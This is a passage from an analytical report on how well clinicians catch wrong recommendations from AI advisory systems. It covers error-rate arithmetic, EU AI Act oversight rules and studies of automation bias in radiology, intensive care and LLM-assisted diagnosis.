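A nurse who rejects the software's recommended dose has to choose another, which could be worse. This choice becomes harder if staff rarely set doses without the software.

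A nurse may be sure that a dose is wrong but need a senior doctor's permission to change it. Even when nurses have the authority to change a dose, a hospital can weaken it by requiring a written explanation when they reject the system's advice but not when they accept it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

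The nurse usually needs all five conditions, so an assessor can't rely on evidence about only one of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can fail. The scripted override test in the Bureau Veritas guidelines covers only intervention.

### How much harmful advice gets through?

The rate at which people act on harmful advice equals the rate of harmful advice multiplied by the chance that the person misses it, given that it is harmful. If H means that the advice is harmful, and M that the person misses the error and acts on it, then:

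P(H and M) = P(H) × P(M | H)

If 10 recommendations in 10,000 are harmful and staff miss 3 of those 10, then P(M | H) is 0.3. Staff act on harmful advice in 3 of the 10,000 cases, and the override stops 70% of the harmful advice.

The overall override rate can't replace P(M | H) in this calculation. Suppose staff reject 20% of all recommendations but are no better than chance at choosing which ones. They stop only 20% of the harmful advice, and they also reject 20% of the good advice. A high override rate at a hospital shows that staff feel free to refuse recommendations, but not that they refuse the right ones.

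Measuring P(M | H) directly is slow when errors are rare. If the adviser makes one harmful error in 1,000 cases, an assessor needs about 100,000 cases to observe 100 errors, and someone must then establish which recommendations were wrong. An alternative is to measure the two parts separately. Engineers test the software to find its error rate, psychologists plant errors in a sample of cases to find what fraction staff miss, and the assessor multiplies the two rates. This works only if the planted errors occur in the same kinds of cases as the real ones.

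### Why multiplying averages gives the wrong answer

In this invented example, the adviser and the person both do worse on hard cases:

| Type of case | Share of cases | Adviser's error rate | Errors the person misses | Harmful recommendations per 10,000 cases | Accepted errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.0005 | 5% | 4.5 | 0.225 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.0055 | 60% | 5.5 | 3.3 |
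| All | 100% | 0.001 | 10.5%, averaged over cases | 10 | 3.525 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.001 × 0.105, or about 1.05 accepted errors per 10,000 cases. The true figure is about 3.5, more than three times as high. Routine cases make up 90% of the weight in the 10.5% average, but more than half of the adviser's errors occur in hard cases. The person misses about 35% of the errors the adviser makes.

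The same calculation works for any number of case types. Let a(x) be the chance that the adviser gives harmful advice in case x, and m(x) the chance that the person misses it if it does. Using E for the average over all cases:

E[a(x) m(x)] = E[a(x)] × E[m(x)] + cov(a, m)

The covariance, cov(a, m), is the average of (a(x) − E[a]) × (m(x) − E[m]). It is positive when the adviser's errors tend to occur where the person is more likely to miss them. In the example, it equals the difference between the two answers, 0.0002475, or about 2.5 per 10,000 cases.

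The override reduces accepted errors by a factor of about 2.8. Calculating from the averages gives a factor of 9.5, which would wrongly suggest that the override deserves close to the tenfold credit that process plants conventionally give for an operator's response to an alarm.

The covariance can also be negative. If the person missed about 11% of errors in routine cases and 5% in hard ones, the average would still be 10.5%, but accepted errors would fall to about 0.8 per 10,000 cases. This could happen if the adviser's errors came mainly from problems that are obvious at the bedside. But there are good reasons to expect a positive covariance with learned advisers. Blurred images and incomplete records make a case harder for both the clinician and the model. So does a rare disease, because the clinician has seldom seen it and the training data contain few examples. If clinicians also labelled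 the training data, the model may have learned their mistakes.

### What engineers learned from redundant software

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make systems more reliable by running two or more separately written programs. They hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the evidence. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

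The explanation, due to Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, is that some inputs are harder to program for than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two teams that work separately may produce programs that fail independently on any given input, so the chance that both fail on it is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes:

E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, when one program fails, the input was probably hard, and the other program is more likely to fail too. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail with probability 0.000034, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 100 times as high.

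In a later model by Littlewood and Douglas Miller, different teams can find different inputs difficult. The model replaces the variance with a covariance, as in the formula for the adviser and the person, so redundancy can work better than it would if failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this benefit for a real system. They concluded that engineers must measure the dependence between failures rather than assume there is none.

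Redundancy was still useful in the Knight and Leveson experiment, where groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. A human check can similarly be worth having even when it helps much less than the averages suggest.

### A model of computer-aided screening

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Ideally, the reader examines the mammogram before looking at the marks, so a cancer goes unnoticed only if the reader and the software both overlook it. But Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would always follow this order, or that they would judge a marked area as they would one they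 had found themselves.

They therefore used a model that makes no assumption about how the software influences the reader. If failure means missing a cancer, then for each class of cases:

P(reader fails) = P(software fails) × P(reader fails | software fails) + P(software succeeds) × P(reader fails | software succeeds)

They illustrated it with invented figures of a realistic size, in which 90% of cancers are easy to find and 10% are difficult:

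| Type of cancer | Software misses | Reader misses if the software marks it | Reader misses if the software does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. A tenfold cut in the software's failures on easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on those cancers when the software doesn't mark them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though difficult cancers are much rarer. A developer who wants to help users should therefore improve the advice where users depend on it most, though this may barely improve the software's average accuracy.

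Error rates also depend on the mix of cases. If 20% of the cancers in a trial of the same software are difficult, readers miss 23.5%, so the trial result does not apply directly to a clinic where only 10% are difficult. Similarly, if a second hospital uses the same dose adviser and has equally capable staff but twice the share of hard cases, its staff accept about 6.8 errors per 10,000 cases instead of 3.5.

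Dividing cases into two classes is only an approximation, since some hard cases are harder than others. People also change, and Strigini and colleagues note that readers might become less attentive as the software improves, or become better at spotting its failures.

### When advice replaces a correct decision

Showing whether the adviser makes patients safer requires comparing the person's decisions with the adviser to the same person's decisions alone. Counting accepted errors is not enough, because the person might have made some of them without the software, while others replaced a decision that would have been right.

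In another invented example, two doctors each accept 3.5 harmful recommendations per 10,000 cases. For simplicity, neither makes new errors by rejecting good advice.

| Harmful decisions per 10,000 cases | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 5 | 2 |
| Prevented by good advice | 4 | 1.5 |
| Added by bad advice | 2.5 | 3 |
| Working with the adviser | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An advisory system can improve a generalist doctor's decisions and worsen a specialist's. If a standard gives credit for human oversight based on how much safer the system is when a person checks its recommendations than when someone follows all of them, both doctors could earn the same credit. A hospital would want only the generalist to use the system, but the standard doesn't compare how each doctor performs with and without it.

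An assessor can't work out the unaided error rate from cases where the adviser failed, because wrong advice may cause more errors than no advice. Strigini and colleagues point out that even a tool that its users ignore could distract them. Some cases therefore need to be decided without the tool. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms twice, once with computer marks and once without. In such a trial, the tool's net effect on correct decisions is the share of decisions it aided minus the share it hindered.

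An average can hide both benefit and harm. The original trial found no significant overall difference, but an exploratory reanalysis suggested that the tool slightly helped weaker readers with easy cancers and hindered the six best readers with difficult ones.

People often describe such harm as over-reliance. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, warn that the term can misrepresent the causes and lead to training that does not address all of them. For instance, a reader who has not decided to trust the software might still examine unmarked areas less closely because its marks draw attention elsewhere.

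When nobody could do the task alone in the time available, the fair comparison is with whatever the advisory system would replace, such as an older alarm or a second member of staff.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets the Act's main requirement for human oversight. In the text adopted in 2024, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

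- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

The automation bias provision directly addresses advisory systems, but it requires only awareness of the bias. A doctor who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong diagnosis from the system.

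Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A second check should help, but its value also depends on covariance, since two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

The organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duty under Article 26. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in that role. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

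None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because of the postponement mentioned earlier for aviation. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley reports. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply:

- from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure;
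- from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A private clinic could therefore keep using a dose adviser bought in July 2028 without Article 14 ever applying to it. The exemption also gives the maker a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make errors easier to notice.

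A more general duty on AI literacy already applies. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Before the Omnibus revised the rule, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### Narrow and preparatory tasks under Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category. As adopted in 2024, it covers a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold:

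1. The system performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, though Mondaq notes that the Omnibus reduced the information required for registration.

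The exemption is limited. In emergency patient triage, which Annex III covers, software that puts a caller's details into a standard form might qualify because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that recommends how urgently to treat the caller would not qualify, even if a nurse can reject the recommendation, because it is meant to influence the decision and probably profiles the patient as well.

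Preparatory tasks are harder to judge. Suppose software summarises a patient's record before a nurse assesses the case, and the summary leaves out a severe allergy. The software has recommended nothing, but the nurse lacks the information needed to notice the danger. A provider could sincerely call this preparation even though the omission changes the outcome.

Most machine learning advisers in medicine can't use Article 6(3), because they are high-risk as medical devices that need outside assessment, not through Annex III. If the proposed changes to Europe's device classes moved an adviser into a class that doesn't need outside assessment, it would no longer be high-risk on that basis. Aviation systems come under separate rules that EASA is preparing, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

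### Which conditions does the Act cover?

The Act covers competence and authority most clearly. It also includes provisions meant to help people notice errors, but contains little about time or independent information.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the error | A design that lets people monitor the system, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | What share of errors they should catch |
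| Has information the system lacks | Nothing specific; the instructions must describe the system's limitations | Whether the person sees anything beyond the system's own inputs |
| Has time | Nothing specific; oversight must suit the context, and staff must have support | How many recommendations one person can check |
| Is competent | Deployers must assign competent, trained people | What level of skill is enough, and how to test it |
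| Has authority | People must be able to disregard or override the output, and deployers must give them the authority to do so | Whether refusing causes them delay or trouble |

The Act does not expressly require anyone to measure any of the five. It also doesn't require an estimate of P(M | H) or a comparison with people working alone. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and test it against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. A regulator could argue that these tests should include human oversight where the provider relies on it to control a risk, but the Act contains no such explicit requirement. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a training record or a working override button cannot establish.

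Technical standards could fill part of this gap. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them, and that providers who follow them will be presumed to comply. A standard for advisory systems could require providers to report how many of the system's errors users catch, separately for routine and hard cases, and how well the same users perform without the system.

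## Do people reject wrong advice in practice?

Clinicians reject some wrong advice but accept a large share of it. Intensive care doctors in a simulation failed to stop about one in six dangerous drug doses, and radiologists gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a false score. In routine care, clinicians dismiss many drug warnings that deserve attention. Yet people who receive advice they can override often do better on average than people working alone, so an assessor has to weigh that benefit against these errors.

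### Computer marks on mammograms

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues at City University in London, who studied a tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), they assembled images from 60 women, half of whom had cancer. The tool had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers, about twice the failure rate in an earlier trial, and the researchers tried to keep readers from noticing the difference. Twenty readers using the tool's marks recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same images without the tool. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the gap was widest for those the tool had failed to mark.

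The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues avoids this problem because the same readers worked with and without the marks. For the 44 weaker readers, the tool raised the chance of catching an easier cancer by 1.6 percentage points, or less than one extra cancer per reader across the 45 easier cases. For the six best readers, it lowered the chance of catching a difficult cancer by 14.5 points, or about two of the 15 difficult cases. Six readers is few, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after seeing the data. Still, the manufacturer had stated on the label that the tool did not increase the risk of missing a lesion when readers used it as directed.

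Results from American clinics were also disappointing. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a large study in which accuracy was 0.871 with computer marks and 0.919 without them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 digital mammograms read with the marks with about 130,000 read without them. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the marks and 87.3% without, and the marks did not improve any measure of performance. Neither study assigned patients at random, and these tools are older than the neural networks now on the market.

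### False scores and biased models

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

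| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. However, the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones and had no baseline of radiologists working alone. If an inexperienced reader would have rated 60% of the images correctly without advice, correct suggestions raised that figure by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If the unaided figure was 40%, wrong suggestions lowered it by only 20 points. The suggestions in the experiment were also wrong far more often than anyone would accept in a product on sale.

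In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points from the unaided level.

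The researchers also tested whether explanations helped. They showed some clinicians the chest X-ray with highlights on the areas that had most influenced the model. For the biased models, these areas were often irrelevant to the disease, which could have alerted a careful reader. With explanations, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased.

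By a rough calculation from these figures, imperfect advice given without explanations is still worth having on average if fewer than about one case in five is subject to the bias. Above that share, the biased model's loss of 11.3 points outweighs the ordinary model's gain of 2.9. Even when the average improves, patients over 80 would bear the whole loss.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In a 2021 experiment led by Susanne Gaube, people wrote all the advice given to doctors, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* recounts that wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. A second clinician who hears the first one's opinion before checking a dose may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who calculates the dose independently.

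### Wrong answers from language models

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial of how doctors respond to errors in ChatGPT's advice. They report the results in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations if they wished. Half received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

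Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose set included errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because some doctors did not look at the advice and half of the recommendations in the altered set were sound.

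The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that the errors made doctors worse than they would have been alone. A doctor who ignored every wrong recommendation would still score lower than one who received six good ones, because they had less help. The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, which probably explains some of it, but the trial's design cannot separate the harm done by wrong advice from the lost benefit of good advice.

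Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers.

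Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 that had been wrong and spoiled 23 that had been right. The citations strongly predicted how they responded:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

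Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. The sample is small. Doctors who already found the wrong answer plausible may also have judged its sources more favorably, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Relying on the citations was also reasonable on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a source supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others.

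This finding is relevant to the American exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. CORA showed its sources, and the doctors had to assess them one by one. This helped them reject answers with no apparent support but did little to help them reject wrong answers with convincing citations.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The closest evidence on a dose adviser comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with simulated sepsis patients run at Imperial College London by researchers from the group that built the AI Clinician. Each of 38 intensive care doctors worked in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation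 on a screen, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if the system were about to give them automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, assuming that a senior colleague would probably have refused.

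Rejecting 29% of safe recommendations would be a problem in real use. Suppose a hospital's software makes 10,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe. At these rates, doctors would reject about eight of the ten, along with about 2,900 safe recommendations. They are unlikely to keep doing that for long. If they became more lenient to save time, they would probably accept more of the unsafe recommendations.

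A doctor can also refuse a dose and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as:

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor first chooses 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.28, the influence is 0.2. The doctor has rejected the recommendation, but the patient receives 40% more of the drug than the doctor first intended. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so a log of accepted and rejected recommendations could leave out part of the harm.

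In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead. Junior doctors were much more likely to ask for a second opinion, which would help only if a senior colleague was available.

Conditions in the simulation favoured the doctors. The errors were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told participants that the system was unproven at the bedside. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which may have kept the doctors alert. Real staff have advantages too, such as watching a patient over several hours and talking to colleagues. But they would probably accept a moderately wrong dose more often than the participants accepted these extreme ones.

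*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the participants. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on attention to the explanations. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them, so a satisfaction survey is weak evidence that users check the advice.

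The doctors also did not look back more at the patient's chart or monitor after an unsafe recommendation. They may have recognised the dangerous doses mainly because they had just worked out doses of their own.

### Warnings and readings in routine care

People can also reject advice that they should follow, as some pilots do with TCAS advisories. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists both excessive reliance and excessive distrust as hazards. Drug warnings are the best-studied example. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click.

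Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 such alerts in American outpatient care. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged only about 53% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. The result depended heavily on the type of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has an allergy to the drug | 77.4% | 92% |
| The dose does not suit the patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

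Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. An assessor therefore could not tell from the override rates alone whether doctors were right to dismiss an alert.

Inappropriate overrides were also associated with harm in a 2018 study of intensive care units by Adrian Wong and colleagues. Reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

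The same difficulty arises with learned advisers. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent evaluation of a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Given 100 alerts, a team that judged every one correctly would dismiss 88 and treat the other 12 patients. A team that dismissed 88 at random would have the same override rate but would ignore about 11 of the 12 patients with sepsis.

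Clinicians accept wrong output in routine care as well. Software in electrocardiogram machines prints a suggested reading of the heart's rhythm, which a doctor is supposed to check. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of patients for whom the software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. This is one of the few direct measurements of how often clinicians accept wrong advice in ordinary practice.

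### Where advice helped

Some of the strongest favourable evidence from routine care comes from a study of AI Consult, a language-model tool used in primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must view the comments behind a red one, and they always make the decision. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to use the tool and others to work as usual.

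Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study involved real patients and rightly compared these clinicians with others working without advice. But the reviewers judged written notes, and the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported feeling better. OpenAI also supplied the model and took part in the study.

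At first, some clinicians did not respond to the signals. Penda later appointed colleagues to encourage use of the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they used it. After that, clinicians with the tool left far fewer red signals unresolved than the comparison group, whose signals the software recorded but did not show. A clinic that used the same software without this support might not get the same result.

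Newer breast screening software also has better evidence behind it than the older tools did. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Radiologists decided whom to recall, but the software's scores determined how many radiologists read each image, so the software did more than advise.

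Language models have had mixed results when doctors use them on written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so many doctors with access seem to have left good advice unused.

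In a later trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on decisions about managing patients, but the doctors took longer. The same paper notes that reviews published in 2026 found an average benefit on several measures of diagnosis, though results varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. Most of this evidence comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, so it provides little information about doctors who receive advice while still questioning the patient.

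In a hospital study of more than 590,000 patient encounters with a sepsis alert called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This is encouraging, but the alert may not account for the whole difference, because staff may have responded more slowly to unclear cases or on busier wards.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, the researchers could not tell from specialists' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's material. They took this as evidence that the doctors had not simply copied it. This is reassuring about copying, but the analysis did not isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, which is when the doctors' independence would matter most.

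### What helps people notice errors?

Training alone does not reliably stop people from following wrong advice. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

More evidence supports asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice. This gives them something to compare the advice with, and it may explain why the intensive care doctors noticed so many extreme doses. In laboratory tasks, people looking for signs of cancer in images also missed fewer when they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA wrongly disagreed. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues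 (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The method can therefore make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

A screen that enforces the order is safer than an instruction, which readers may not follow. Another option is to show advice only on request. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, nine readers could click on a suspicious area to see whether the software had flagged it. They detected more cancers than they did without the software and took no longer. However, this design doesn't help with areas that a reader never notices.

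Showing people how reliable the advice is can help or hurt, depending on what the display contains. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes work by Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in which telling participants in a cancer detection task how accurate the AI was made them rely on it too much. A high overall accuracy figure may encourage people to stop checking the advice.

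A rating for each case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, generated by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two displays together, but Kunar and colleagues' result suggests that the traffic-light ratings produced most of the improvement.

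The traffic light is a kind of run-time monitor, and the errors the researchers planted are an easy test for it. There was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make the same errors. If ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own because a case is rare or confusing, the other models may well make it too, and the light will then be green for a wrong answer.

Explanations have the weakest record of helping people reject wrong advice. Besides the results from Jabbour and Nagendran, *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations written by a language model increased doctors' agreement with its diagnoses, even though they contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can increase trust in incorrect recommendations, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A maker who wants credit for explanations would need to show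 that they help users reject wrong advice, not only that users like them.

### Does skill decline with long use?

A clinician's ability to catch errors may also change after months of relying on the software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

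A fall of six points is large, but lost skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Even with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is lower than the rate before the tool was introduced. Randomised trials have usually found that such tools raise detection, so something else had probably changed as well. The study does not yet prove that AI erodes unaided skill, but it is a good reason to measure that skill over time.

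In the Kenyan study, by contrast, clinicians who used AI Consult triggered fewer red signals with their first notes as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning from earlier comments. Timing may explain the difference. AI Consult commented on work that the clinician had already done, while the colonoscopy tool pointed out growths during the search. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

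### What could an assessor infer for a new product?

The measured shares of wrong advice that got through vary too much for an assessor to borrow one for a new product:

| Evidence | Setting | Source of the errors | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Laboratory | Planted | 80% for inexperienced readers, 55% for very experienced ones |
| Chanda and colleagues | Written questions | The model's own | 35%, when the doctor was right at first |
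| Festor and colleagues | Simulated ward | Planted and extreme | 17%, or 8% if a request for senior help counts as a catch |
| Electrocardiogram readings | Routine care | The software's own | About 25% |

The radiologists would have made some of these mistakes anyway, since they also misrated about a fifth of the images when the suggestion was right.

Safety analysts for process plants conventionally assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. Only the 8% figure is that low, and it depends on extreme errors, no time pressure and a senior colleague who always makes the right decision. For wrong advice that looks plausible, it would be more realistic to start by assuming that operators accept a quarter or a third of it, so their review would reduce the error rate by a factor of only three or four. For inexperienced users who cannot easily check the advice, the assessor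 may have little basis for giving any credit for human review.

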